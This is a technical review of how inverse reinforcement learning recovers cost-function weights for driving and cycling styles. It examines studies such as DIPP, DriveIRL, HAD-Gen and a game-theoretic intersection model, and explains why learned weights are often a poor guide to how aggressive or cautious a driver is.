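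Several of their choices affect what the weights can mean. They divided every feature by its largest value in the dataset, which makes the weights easier to compare with each other but ties them to that dataset. The recorded paths were too noisy to match the smooth candidates, so they replaced each human path with a smooth curve between the same start and end conditions. A jerk weight learned from those curves reflects little of how the driver used the pedals. They also fixed the collision weight at −10 (theirs is a reward function, so penalties are negative) because this predicted the drivers better than learning it. They still learned the headway weights. They caution that the learned function is "somehow tailored" to their setting.

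Selecting the data can remove a driving style before learning begins. For their urban planner with 10 to 30 candidates, Huang and colleagues learned weights only from the car that recorded each scene, reasoning that its driving contained no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. They also left out scenes with an average speed below 3 metres per second. Weights learned from such data can describe how a planner should drive, but not how much human drivers differ in aggressiveness.

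A further shortcut is to compare the human path with only the lowest-cost path under the current weights. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) either samples paths and adjusts the cost function by their difference from the recorded ones, or takes this shortcut by replacing the sampling with an optimiser. For the driver who goes 80% of the time, the shortcut would never let the weights settle. The comparison pushes them towards waiting whenever going has the lowest cost, and four times as hard towards going whenever waiting does. This matters much less in problems where the best path shifts gradually with the weights.

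### Training weights through the planner

A differentiable planner learns its weights without using path probabilities. It plans a path, measures how far that path is from the human's, and calculates how the distance would change if each weight were slightly higher.

A simple planner might choose only a speed v, by minimising ½[(w₁(v − 15))² + (w₂(v − 10))²]. The speed limit is 15 metres per second and the car is travelling at 10, so the first term penalises slowness and the second penalises a change of speed. The planner therefore chooses v = (15w₁² + 10w₂²) / (w₁² + w₂²), which is 12.5 when the weights are equal. If the human drove at 14, the planner was too slow. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.1 would raise its speed by about 0.24, and lowering w₂ would also raise it. Training continues until w₁ is twice w₂, and the planner then chooses 14.

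Huang and colleagues call their differentiable planner DIPP, for differentiable integrated prediction and planning. It has no simple formula for the best path, so it proceeds in steps:

1. A neural network predicts the movements of the ten nearest road users and proposes a starting path for the car, as a series of accelerations and steering angles over five seconds.
2. The planner approximates its cost terms by straight lines around that path, solves the simplified problem, and moves part of the way to the solution. This is the Gauss-Newton method. DIPP repeats it twice during training and up to 50 times in tests.
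3. The program compares the result with the human's path and traces the error back through every step of the optimiser, to the cost weights, the predictions and the starting path, and adjusts all of them.

The training data were about 114,000 seven-second pieces of urban driving. These are the weights before and after learning:

| Cost term | Tuned by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from speed limit | 0.1 | 0.055 |
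| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Rate of steering | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Distance from lane centre | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Angle to lane direction | 5 | 3.23 |
| Passing a red light | 10 | 10 (fixed) |
| Closeness to other road users | 10 | 10 (fixed) |

The weights affect how the car drives. With the learned weights, the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 1.83 to 1.58 metres. In 100 simulated scenes, the share in which the car crashed or left its route fell from 13% to 5%.

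The learned weights are hard to interpret because they apply to quantities in different units. The weight on the angle to the lane, measured in radians, is 59 times the weight on speed, measured in metres per second. Yet a car that points 6 degrees away from the lane direction incurs a cost of about 0.06, and one that drives 5 metres per second below the limit incurs about 0.04. Huang and colleagues warn that the learned weights partly serve to balance these scales, so they may not reflect the weights in human driving and do not suit other planners.

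Huang and colleagues chose the closeness weight themselves instead of learning it from the recorded driving. They fixed it at a high value so that the planner would treat safety almost as a fixed rule. A reader would check this weight first for signs of aggression, but its value of 10 in the table would be the same however closely the recorded drivers followed other cars.

### Where other parts of the system decide

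Weights can reveal driving style only if the cost function determines what the car does. In DIPP, the neural network also influences this. When Huang and colleagues replaced the network's starting path with a fixed one that neither steered nor accelerated, the average error rose from 1.58 to 2.67 metres. Replacing the learned weights with hand-tuned ones raised it only to 1.83 metres. The difference between the two changes was smaller in simulation, where the system failed in 17% of scenes with the fixed path and 13% with the hand-tuned weights, compared with 5% for the full system.

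The starting path matters because the optimiser improves it through small changes. Crossing ahead of an oncoming car and crossing behind it may both be good solutions with a region of very high cost between them, so the planner will usually end up with whichever it started near. In that case, the network's starting path determines whether the driving looks bold or cautious, and the weights only smooth the result. Training encourages this, because Huang and colleagues limited the optimiser to two steps partly so that the network would learn to propose good paths itself. A wider search may help. *Velocity Field* (2024) describes a variant that keeps DIPP's cost function but uses a planner that repeatedly samples paths.

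The predictions can also make a car cautious. In one of DIPP's test scenes, the network predicted that a cyclist would move in front of the car, so the planner slowed down, much as the human driver had. The cyclist never moved across. If the network had predicted that the cyclist would stay out of the car's path, the same weights would have produced a faster path. Huang and colleagues compare these predictions to a driver's beliefs. Someone who reads only the weights would miss the difference between two drivers who care equally about safety but disagree about what a cyclist will do.

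An engineer can read from DIPP's weights how the planner trades off acceleration against lane position once the general course is set, and can change that tradeoff. But the engineer can't tell from the weights with any confidence whether the planner will yield or go.

Weights are a better guide to driving style in planners that score candidate paths with a plain weighted sum, because these planners compare yielding and going by the same sum. Other rules still affect which path the car follows. Rosbach and colleagues' planner takes the path with the highest reward among those that satisfy its constraints. Huang and colleagues' urban planner is meant to produce a coarse path for another planner to refine, so its comfort weights may not fully determine how comfortable the final path is. In both designs, the weights show how the planner ranks the paths that it generated and was allowed to choose.

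Gu, Dolan and Lee's swerve planner shows that a driver's style may not appear in the weights at all. The researchers asked four people to drive around cones on a closed course and learned five path weights for each, covering distance from the centreline, sharpness of the swerve and closeness to the obstacle. A separate step set the speed, using its own learned limits on acceleration. In the scene with a single obstacle, two drivers had nearly identical weights, including 0.20 and 0.19 for closeness, but their sideways acceleration limits were 0.60 and 1.40 metres per second squared. The higher limit allows the second driver to take the same bend about 50% faster. The researchers described the first driver as the most conservative in the group, which a reader could not have known from the weights. The numbers are rough because each driver's weights were fitted only once per scene, but even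 perfect data would not solve the problem, since the path weights don't control speed.

### Filters and neural scorers

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that departs further from a readable sum. The team developed it at the self-driving company Motional and drove it on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 paths, removes unsafe ones with a filter, and scores the rest with a neural network of about 88,700 parameters. The team trained the network with the maximum-entropy method on more than 500 hours of driving.

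The filter simulates the car following a candidate path for one second and then braking firmly, while all other vehicles brake hard. It rejects the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 1.5 metres at any point. Phan-Minh and colleagues ran the same trained network with and without this filter on 3,000 simulated scenes. The filter lowered the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006 and the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001, and the car made slightly less progress. The car therefore became much milder by a common measure of aggressive driving, although its learned preferences had not changed.

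The human's path is not among the candidates, so the network learns from the nearest candidate left after the researchers remove any that might be unsafe. Without this filter, the collision rate in their tests rose from 0.001 to 0.036. But the filter also meant that if a human driver followed the car ahead too closely, the network learned from a safer path than the one the human took.

DriveIRL's score is still a weighted sum, Σ wₖyₖ, with one term each for time to collision, the gap and speeds relative to the car ahead, jerk, sideways acceleration, continuity with the car's past motion, and the speed limit. But each yₖ is now a network output rather than a measured quantity. The network processes each feature separately and then lets the features influence one another, so the term labelled "jerk" may depend on how close the next car is. A large weight on that term therefore doesn't mean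 that the planner penalises jerk heavily in any given scene.

Phan-Minh and colleagues also trained a version that kept the features separate, which would make its terms easier to interpret because each depends on a single feature. This version drove worse, with a collision rate of 0.018 against 0.001 and a comfort score of 0.784 against 0.840. Huang and colleagues lost nothing by using a plain weighted sum in their urban planner, but they tested whether a planner picked the human's path from a list. Phan-Minh and colleagues let the car follow its own choices for ten seconds, during which small errors add up. The loss in performance from using a readable sum may therefore be larger in driving than it appears in a matching test.

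The filter in DriveIRL can still be read directly because its rules and thresholds are explicit, and so can the importance of whole features. Removing time to collision from the inputs raised the collision rate to 0.055, and removing continuity with past motion lowered the comfort score to 0.697. These experiments show which information the planner needs, but not how much delay it accepts for more safety, which is what people want to read as a style.

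### Whether a human driver minimises the sum

Engineers can check how much a planner's cost function determines its path by changing a weight and watching the result, but with a human driver they can only check predictions. Using recordings from Highway 101, Huang, Wu and Lv took the three most probable candidate paths and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's true position after five seconds. The average error was 2.07 metres with weights learned for each driver and 2.68 metres with weights shared by all drivers. Standard formulas for car-following and lane-changing missed by 4.50 metres, though they made only one prediction per scene instead of three. The weighted sum therefore captures some of how these drivers behave, including differences between them.

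It also leaves a good deal out. When Huang and colleagues gave their urban planner the true future movements of all other traffic, errors remained. They attribute these to the small number of candidate paths and to a linear cost that "cannot fully reflect" how a person evaluates a path. DIPP's planned paths had an average jerk of 0.15 metres per second cubed, while the human drives in the same scenes had 1.71. Some of the human figure is probably noise in the recorded positions, but the difference is so large that it isn't clear the planner learned the drivers' preferences about comfort.

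IRL returns weights even for a driver who makes no trade-offs. Suppose a driver learned the two-second rule from an instructor and always follows it. In the headway example, where w₂/w₁ = h², the fit would give a closeness weight four times the delay weight. A driver who actually balanced delay against closeness would shorten the headway when in a hurry, to about 1.4 seconds if the delay weight doubled, while the rule-follower would stay at 2 seconds. Recordings from ordinary days can't distinguish the two drivers, because both keep the same headway and receive the same weights.

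## What researchers have read from the learned weights

Researchers have represented driving styles as learned weights since at least 2004. In the first studies, they chose the styles themselves and tested only whether a program could learn them. Later studies used the weights to draw new conclusions about drivers, for example that they are courteous or accept more risk than others.

### Styles performed on request

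Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a program five driving styles on a simulated highway, including hitting as many other cars as possible. They aimed to reproduce the driving, and warned that the program might never recover the driver's actual reward function, even if it scored about as well as the driver on that function.

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, moved to real highways. Sheng and colleagues recount that Kuderer's team learned separate policies for two drivers, and that the policies differed in average acceleration and jerk. Learned policies can therefore preserve a difference between two people, but comparing two people can't show whether the difference is one of style.

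A master's thesis from Delft offers a more controlled test, with bicycles instead of cars. Andretta (2022), in *Learning cycling styles using experimental trajectory data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten male students to ride the same route six times, two laps in each of three styles. In the cautious style they kept as far as possible from obstacles and other cyclists, never overtook and avoided abrupt acceleration. In the normal style they rode as usual. In the aggressive style they minimised their travel time without breaking the law or endangering anyone. Andretta divided the rides into 115 straight segments and 147 turns and fitted six weights to each, which penalised speeding up, braking, travel time, riding faster than the desired speed, riding slower than it, and distance from the middle of the path.

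Most of the weights differed in the expected direction. Cautious rides had higher penalties on speeding up and exceeding the desired speed, and aggressive rides had higher penalties on travel time. On straight segments, the instructed style accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the ranking of four weights, but only 10% for braking and 17% for distance from the middle. All six weights separated cautious from aggressive rides. Normal and aggressive rides were harder to tell apart, especially in turns, where only the weights on travel time and exceeding the desired speed differed significantly.

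Andretta also used the average weights from some rides to predict the paths of others. On straight segments, predictions for the aggressive test rides were off by an average of 0.80 metres with the aggressive weights, 1.21 metres with the normal weights and 1.31 metres with the cautious ones. In turns, the aggressive and normal weights did almost equally well, with errors of 0.26 and 0.29 metres.

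This is good evidence that learned weights can reflect a deliberate change in riding. It is weaker evidence about style as a habit, because the same ten people produced all three sets of weights. The instructions also nearly named the features, since riders told to minimise travel time received a high weight on travel time. Each rider's desired speed was their own average in the normal laps, so the two speed weights compare riders with their own normal riding rather than with other riders. The significance tests treat every segment as independent, although the segments come from only ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

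Andretta included distance from the middle of the path as a measure of safety margins and expected the cautious rides to have the highest penalty on it, but they had the lowest. She suggests that cautious riders may have been keeping clear of the other lane. Errors in the positioning data may also have affected the weight, since about a fifth of the recorded paths looked shifted sideways. Andretta knew the instructions, so she could look for an explanation, but a researcher who had only the weights might have concluded that these riders cared less about safety.

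### Concern for other drivers

A driver who cuts in may be indifferent to the driver behind or may simply be in a hurry. To separate the two, some researchers add the other person's interests to the sum. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with social value orientation, a measure from social psychology. It is an angle φ that divides a driver's concern between two people:

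utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

At 0° the driver is an egoist, at 45° the driver gives both people equal weight, and at 90° only the other person counts. A negative angle describes someone who gains from the other's loss. The tangent of the angle, φ, is the weight on the other person divided by the weight on oneself.

If merging now saves a driver 4 seconds and delays the driver behind by 3, and rewards are measured in seconds saved, the first driver will merge when 4 cos φ is greater than 3 sin φ, which holds for angles from 0° to 53°. An egoist (0°) and a driver who values both people equally (45°) would both merge, so an observer could not tell them apart. If the delay rose to 5 seconds, the limit would fall to 39° and only the egoist would merge. Estimating the angle therefore requires situations in which the two people's interests conflict enough that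 drivers with different angles act differently. Schwarting and colleagues estimated it from observed driving and reduced their errors in predicting human paths by 25%.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had used a narrower idea of courtesy. Their courtesy term penalises the car by the amount it increases the other driver's cost compared with some alternative, and is zero if the other driver is no worse off. The alternative could be that the car is absent, that it does all it can to help, or that it carries on as before. In a simulation where a human wanted to turn right in front of the car, a courteous car went first if the alternative was carrying on as before, and yielded under the other two definitions. Readers therefore need to know which definition the researchers used to interpret a high courtesy weight.

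To find out whether people are courteous, Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one set of weights to 100 of them without the courtesy term, and another set with it:

| Cost term | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Difference from speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
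| Rate of steering | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to surrounding cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

On the other 53 lane changes, the planner with courtesy produced paths closer to the human ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues conclude that humans are probably trying to be courteous too.

The other rows complicate that conclusion. Adding the courtesy term cut the speed weight to about a hundredth of its earlier value and multiplied the jerk weight by more than a hundred. Both columns use the same units, so the weights can be compared directly. Although both columns describe the same lane changes, a reader might infer from the first that the drivers care about speed and from the second that they care about a smooth ride. The higher jerk weight could also explain part of the improvement, since it makes merging smoother whether or not the driver is thinking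 of anyone else. A test that added courtesy and kept the other weights fixed would have separated the two effects.

### Individual drivers

The lane-change weights describe an average driver, but Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, fitted a planner to each of four people. One of them, Driver 3, had professional training as a test driver. Each person drove a simulated oval track for 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes among seven slow cars, with a target speed of 50 km/h.

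Their model has requirements in place of plain cost terms: stay in the middle of the lane, hold the target speed, keep the ride comfortable and keep a safe distance. It learns what some of these requirements are for each driver, and how far the driver tolerates departures from them. A small tolerance acts much like a large weight. The tolerances below are the square roots of the variances that Menner and colleagues report:

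| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Driver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration limit (m/s²) | 2.70 | 1.49 | 7.28 | 2.84 |
| Minimum distance to other cars (m) | 7.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Extra distance, in seconds of travel | 4.1 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Tolerance around target speed (m/s) | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Tolerance around safe distance (m) | 13 | 35 | 2.1 | 24 |

In the first three rows, Driver 3 is consistently the boldest and Driver 2 the most cautious. The last row reverses this. Driver 3, the test driver, has by far the smallest tolerance for breaking the safe distance, and would seem the strictest about safety to someone who read tolerances as weights. This happens because each tolerance applies to the driver's own safe distance, which at 50 km/h is about 59 metres for Driver 3 and 111 metres for Driver 2. Driver 2 could seldom have kept that distance on a short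 track full of slow cars. Menner and colleagues recognise that the differences in scale come from these individual distances. Safety weights can be compared between drivers only if safety is defined the same way for all of them.

The fitted planners drove much like the people they copied. The planners for Drivers 1, 2 and 4 matched their drivers' speeds in the bends, at 9.5, 7 and 8 metres per second. On the straights, three of the four people exceeded the target speed, but the planners almost never did. In a test with both lanes blocked by slow cars, Planner 2 braked earliest and Planner 3 braked latest.

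Sheng and colleagues had 42 drivers, enough to look for groups among them. They gave each driver 25 weights, one for each combination of five speed ranges and five ranges of distance to the car in front, rather than weighting quantities such as jerk. One driver's highest weight was for speeds of 28 to 33 metres per second at distances of 24 to 48 metres, and they took this to be the state in which the driver was most comfortable. It could also be the state that traffic most often allowed. They acknowledge something similar for their fourth group, whose preference for low speeds and short distances they say is usual in heavy traffic.

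Sheng and colleagues checked the groups by comparing the drivers' speeds and distances, which were consistent with the weights. This was to be expected, since the weights are attached to ranges of speed and distance. They also tried to assign seven further drivers to groups, using motion data from at most ten car-following episodes per driver. At best, they placed six of the seven (85.7%) in the group indicated by the weights learned from the same drivers' remaining episodes.

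### Seven aggressive vehicles

In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) sorted vehicles into driving styles before learning any weights, rather than after. They wanted to test self-driving cars in simulated traffic with a realistic mix of drivers. They used drone recordings of a highway to calculate the share of time each vehicle spent at low, medium and high risk, as measured by time headway and time to collision. A clustering program then formed three groups, which they named normal (7,776 vehicles), cautious (2,297) and aggressive (7).

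They fitted ten weights to each group by the maximum-entropy method. Theirs is a reward function, so a positive weight means that drivers seek something and a negative weight means that they avoid it:

| Feature | Normal | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −1.36 | −2.86 | −4.41 |
| Forward acceleration | −0.64 | −1.18 | −2.85 |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.49 | 2.90 | 10.10 |
| Forward jerk | −3.28 | −2.82 | 6.19 |
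| Headway to the vehicle in front | −0.52 | 0.17 | −1.30 |
| Headway of the vehicle behind | 0.29 | −0.02 | 1.58 |
| Distance from lane centre | 1.38 | 1.98 | 7.46 |
| Rate of change of that distance | −2.80 | −3.75 | −8.43 |
| Left lane available | −0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Right lane available | 0.45 | 0.26 | 2.84 |

Wang and colleagues point to the weights that fit the groups' labels. The aggressive group has the most negative weight on headway, which they read as accepting more risk, and the largest weight on sideways acceleration, which they read as a tendency to change lanes abruptly. It is also the only group with a positive weight on jerk. The cautious group is the only one with a positive weight on headway to the vehicle in front.

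The other rows are harder to interpret. All three groups have a negative weight on speed, and the aggressive group's is the most negative, which taken literally means that aggressive drivers dislike speed the most. The weights also suggest that all three groups, including the cautious one, like sideways acceleration. A more likely explanation is that the program raises a weight whenever the recorded driving contains more of a feature than the candidate paths do. The candidates here are smooth mathematical curves, which probably contain less sideways movement than real driving.

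The weight on distance from the lane centre is positive for every group, which would mean that all the groups prefer to drive off-centre. Wang and colleagues accept this reading for the aggressive group, but write that normal and cautious drivers favour small distances from the centre, which contradicts the positive weights. The next row also does not fit the picture of aggressive drivers changing lanes abruptly, since the aggressive group has the strongest aversion to moving across the lane.

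The aggressive weights are also larger overall. Their absolute values add up to 45.3, compared with 15.3 for the normal group and 16.1 for the cautious group. Only the ratios between weights describe a trade-off, so a fairer comparison divides each weight by its group's total. Sideways acceleration then makes up 29% of the total in the normal group and 22% in the aggressive group. Headway to the vehicle in front makes up 3.4% and 2.9%, so the normal group now has the larger share on both of these indicators of aggression. The aggressive group still stands out on the other two indicators that Wang and colleagues cite. Distance from the lane centre makes up 16% of its total, compared with 9% in the normal group, and its jerk weight is still the only positive one. Rescaling also makes the speed weights less puzzling, since speed makes up 18% of the total in the cautious group and about 10% in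 the aggressive group.

The small sample may explain why the aggressive weights are so large. In the maximum-entropy model, larger weights mean more predictable choices. Ten weights can easily be combined to make the behaviour of seven vehicles look predictable, and the formula that Wang and colleagues maximise has no penalty on large weights. With 7,776 vehicles, some don't fit the pattern, and accounting for them keeps the weights smaller.

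Seven vehicles are too few to show what aggressive drivers in general care about, though they do show that some vehicles in the recordings spent much of their time close behind others. Each vehicle makes up 14% of the group, so a single tracking error, or one driver whom another car had just cut off, could change the sign of a weight. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error and don't report refitting the weights with one vehicle left out. They cite a good clustering score, but it measures how well the groups separate, not how reliably the weights describe a group of seven.

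As a check, they trained a simulated driver on each set of weights. The aggressive driver's median headway was less than 2 seconds, and the other two drivers' were about 2 seconds. This agrees with the labels, but headway was one of the two quantities used to define the groups. Speed is a more independent test, and the simulated speeds matched the real ones poorly. Although every group had a negative weight on speed, the simulated cars most often drove at about 40 metres per second, and the real ones at about 35.

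Training also accounted for most of the difference in crash rates between the aggressive and cautious styles. When the simulated drivers learned among copies of themselves, 13.6% of the aggressive ones and 3.2% of the cautious ones crashed in tests. When each style kept the same weights but learned among cars that mostly replayed the recordings, the figures were 15.7% and 14.2%.

### Weights at the edge of their range

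A weight can also reflect a limit that the researcher set. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) studied drivers on German highways who had the chance to move into a tight gap in the next lane. Its models assign one utility to cutting in and another to staying, and the difference determines the probability of each choice. Song interprets the simplest model's weights as a view into the "subconscious cost-benefit analysis of drivers".

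Song limited the fitted weights to values between −2 and 2 to prevent overfitting, and three of them ended at the upper limit of 2.000. One is the weight on safety in the utility of cutting in, which Song reads as a sign that perceived safety is a main condition for the manoeuvre. The other two are on the comfort and the efficiency of staying in lane, and Song takes them as a measure of drivers' inertia. Without the limit, all three would probably have been higher, perhaps by very different amounts, so their equal values are not evidence that the three factors matter equally. The limit also affects the other weights, since the fitting program had to adjust them to make up for the three that could not go higher.

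The safety weight is also problematic because its feature measures danger. Song defines the feature as one divided by the time to collision with the car in the other lane, so it rises as a collision gets closer. A positive weight therefore makes cutting in more attractive when it is more dangerous, which is nearly the reverse of Song's interpretation. A separate indicator for times to collision below three seconds also has a positive weight (0.600). These weights may still describe the data correctly, because drivers who cut in do so where cars are close together.

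Song also made the program more sensitive to cut-ins. Only 21.5% of the data were cut-ins, so a program could score well by predicting that every driver stays in lane. To prevent this, Song multiplied the penalty for errors on cut-ins by an "aggressiveness factor" of between 1.5 and 5. This is reasonable for a warning system, but Song acknowledges that the predicted probabilities tend to be too high. The weights therefore describe drivers who cut in more readily than the recorded ones.

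The simplest model's five weights for the driver in the other lane, including −0.344 for safety, can't be evidence about anyone. In this model, that driver gets the same utility from yielding as from carrying on, and the driver's response doesn't affect the value of cutting in. The five weights could therefore take any values without changing the predictions about who cuts in.

On data the models had not seen, the most accurate one was right 76.4% of the time, while always predicting "stay" would have been right 78.5% of the time. Song argues, fairly, that accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. When the simplest model predicted a cut-in, it was right 46.7% of the time, about twice the rate of a random guess, and it found a third of all cut-ins. So the features carry some information about what drivers will do.

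Song's main comparison is less useful because the figures reported for the older model, which is based on physical formulas, are inconsistent. Only 4.4% of that model's cut-in predictions were reportedly right. But it also reportedly found 39% of the cut-ins and recognised 74.3% of the cases where the driver stayed. Since cut-ins made up 21.5% of the data, those two rates imply that about 29% of its cut-in predictions were right.

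### Whether a weighted sum fits at all

Each of these readings depends on the assumption that some fixed weighted sum explains the driving. Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined that assumption in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*. They learned weights for features such as forward acceleration and jerk from human drives. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they found that preferences varied significantly with the driving scenario. A weighted sum may therefore fit each scenario well enough without any single set of weights fitting the driver across all of them.

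A weighted sum of features missed some of the Delft cyclists' behaviour even within one short segment. Fitting the weights removed 87% of the initial mismatch in features on straight segments and 75% in turns. Some of the remaining mismatch was systematic, as aggressive riders sped up towards the end of the straights and the fitted rides did not reproduce this. Andretta suggests that weights which stay constant over time may not fully represent how people ride. For example, a constant penalty on acceleration can't represent a rider's plan to save energy for a final sprint.

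### Three kinds of check

Researchers have tested their readings of weights in ways that support quite different conclusions. Some test whether the weights predict paths or choices left out of the training data. Others use statistics such as headway and speed to compare simulated or recorded motion with what the weights imply. A researcher could also ask people whether drivers with "aggressive" weights seem aggressive.

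| Study | Prediction of unseen driving | Motion statistics | Nearest thing to human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Paths in 53 lane changes | Gap left for the driver behind | None |
| Menner and colleagues | None | Speed, lane position and sideways acceleration | One driver's professional training |
| Andretta | Paths of test rides in each style | Speed along each type of segment | Instructions given to the riders |
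| Sheng and colleagues | None | Speed and distance in each group | None |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Speed, distance, headway and time to collision | None |
| Song | Whether the driver cut in | Cut-in rates at different gaps and speeds | None |

Schwarting and colleagues' 25% reduction in error is a result about predictions, and the difference in acceleration and jerk between Kuderer and colleagues' two drivers is a result about motion statistics.

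Successful predictions are evidence for the cost function as a whole, but not for the name a researcher gives to one of its weights, because renaming a feature doesn't change the predictions. Song's model would predict cut-ins equally well if the safety feature were labelled "danger".

Motion statistics can confirm that a group with a low weight on headway follows closely. They are most informative about quantities that were not used to form the groups or the features, such as speed in Wang and colleagues' simulation, but even then they show only how the cars moved.

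Calling a set of weights "aggressive" requires human judgement, but none of the six studies in the table reports asking anyone to rate the driving. Andretta came closest, because her riders knew which style they had to act out, but she notes that a ride's real style could differ from its label. Wang and colleagues chose the label "aggressive" themselves and gave it to the cluster with the largest share of high-risk driving.

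## A case examined: one safety weight per driver at intersections without signals

Chen and colleagues (2025, later revised) study intersections without traffic lights and describe each driver by a single number, the weight wᵢ on a safety term, where i identifies the driver. All drivers share the same weights on reaching their goal, driving smoothly and making progress. Chen and colleagues report that drivers with a low wᵢ move faster and accelerate harder, and they interpret a low wᵢ as aggressiveness. Their design avoids several faults of earlier studies, so it is a fair test of whether driving style can be read from weights.

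### A game between drivers

Two drivers who meet at a crossing each plan with the other in mind. Chen and colleagues model this as a differential game, in which the players choose continuous paths rather than single moves. Driver i tries to minimise

Jᵢ = ownᵢ + wᵢ × S

Here ownᵢ is the cost of missing the goal, driving unsmoothly and losing time, and S is a safety cost that the cars share. Four global weights, the same for every driver, also multiply the goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety terms.

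In this example with invented numbers, cars A and B arrive together, and each can go or yield. A driver who yields incurs a penalty of 3. S is 10 if both go, 1 if only one goes and 0 if both yield. Driver A's safety weight is 0.2 and driver B's is 1.

| A | B | S | A's cost | B's cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Goes | Yields | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Yields | Goes | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 16 |
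| Yields | Yields | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

A does better by going, whatever B does, and B does better by yielding when A goes. Neither can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps its own, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

The last column is Φ = own_A/w_A + own_B/w_B + S. When only one driver changes plans, that driver's cost changes by wᵢ times the change in Φ. If A switches from yielding to going while B yields, Φ falls by 14 and A's cost falls by 0.2 × 14 = 2.8. A game with such a function is called a weighted potential game, and this game has one because both drivers face the same S. A program can then search for a low point of Φ instead of trying to lower several drivers' costs at once.

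The method has three steps:

1. A neural network takes in one second of recorded motion and outputs a first plan and a weight wᵢ for each car.
2. The program improves one car's path while holding the others fixed, then does the same for the next car. Each of these improvements, called best responses, lowers Φ, so the rounds can't go in circles.
3. During training, the program compares the resulting paths with the recorded ones and adjusts the network, tracing the error back through a differentiable optimiser as DIPP does.

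Chen and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to an equilibrium if there is only one and the best responses are exact or close enough. This guarantees that the program can solve the game, but not that it has given a driver the right weight. If there are several equilibria, which one the program reaches depends on the starting plan. If both drivers in the example had a weight of 1, either car could go first, and Φ would be 4 in both cases. A car might therefore go first because the network's first plan put it first, not because its driver has a low weight.

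### How accurate the paths are

The recordings come from INTERACTION, a public collection of traffic filmed mostly by drones. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the two American intersections that Chen and colleagues used. At the one labelled MA, every approach has a stop sign. At GL, the side approaches have stop signs and traffic on the main road has the right of way.

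Chen and colleagues built each scene around a turning car and added every car whose route conflicted with it. This gave 2,769 scenes at MA, with an average of 3.55 cars, and 1,938 scenes at GL, with an average of 3.09. They trained on 70% of the scenes and tested on the rest. The model sees one second of motion and plans the next three. (The first version gives the planned stretch as one second, but its results for the rival methods are identical to those in the revision, so three is probably right for both.)

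The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) from the revised version. ADE is the mean distance in metres between planned and recorded positions. In the first two columns of results, the planners were given each car's actual final position.

| Method | MA, end point known | GL, end point known | MA, end point unknown | GL, end point unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula | 4.63 | 3.96 | 4.63 | 3.96 |
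| Behaviour cloning (direct imitation) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| DIPP | 0.31 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Diffuser (diffusion model) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| EPO (another potential game) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GameFormer (transformer network) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The model is among the best in every column, but it never leads by more than about 3 centimetres. GameFormer is about as accurate without a readable cost function, so this accuracy is weak evidence that drivers minimise Chen and colleagues' sum.

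A more direct test removes wᵢ and gives all drivers the same safety weight. In the first version, this change raised the error at MA from 0.256 to 0.551 metres, more than any other change the researchers tried. In the revision, it raises the error only from 0.248 to 0.259 metres at MA and from 0.260 to 0.281 metres at GL. Withholding information about the other cars raises the error at MA far more, to 0.425 metres. The individual weights matter somewhat more at the end of the path, where removing them raises the error at GL from 0.37 to 0.47 metres.

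Chen and colleagues now call the loss mild, but they still take it as a sign that modelling individual drivers matters. The test can't show that, because the network calculates a new wᵢ for every scene, so removing wᵢ stops the model from adjusting to the scene as well as to the driver. A fairer comparison would replace wᵢ with a weight that depends only on the manoeuvre and the car's speed. If that version did as well as the original, the gain from wᵢ would not come from modelling individual drivers.

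### What the design gets right

Comparing one weight between drivers is risky when their other weights differ, as the Sporty and Comfort modes in *StyleVLA* showed. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving all drivers the same weights on everything else. A driver with a wᵢ of 0.2 therefore gives safety half as much weight, relative to the other terms, as a driver with 0.4. They also use the same safety distance for every driver, unlike Menner and colleagues. wᵢ must be positive, so no driver can appear to prefer near misses.

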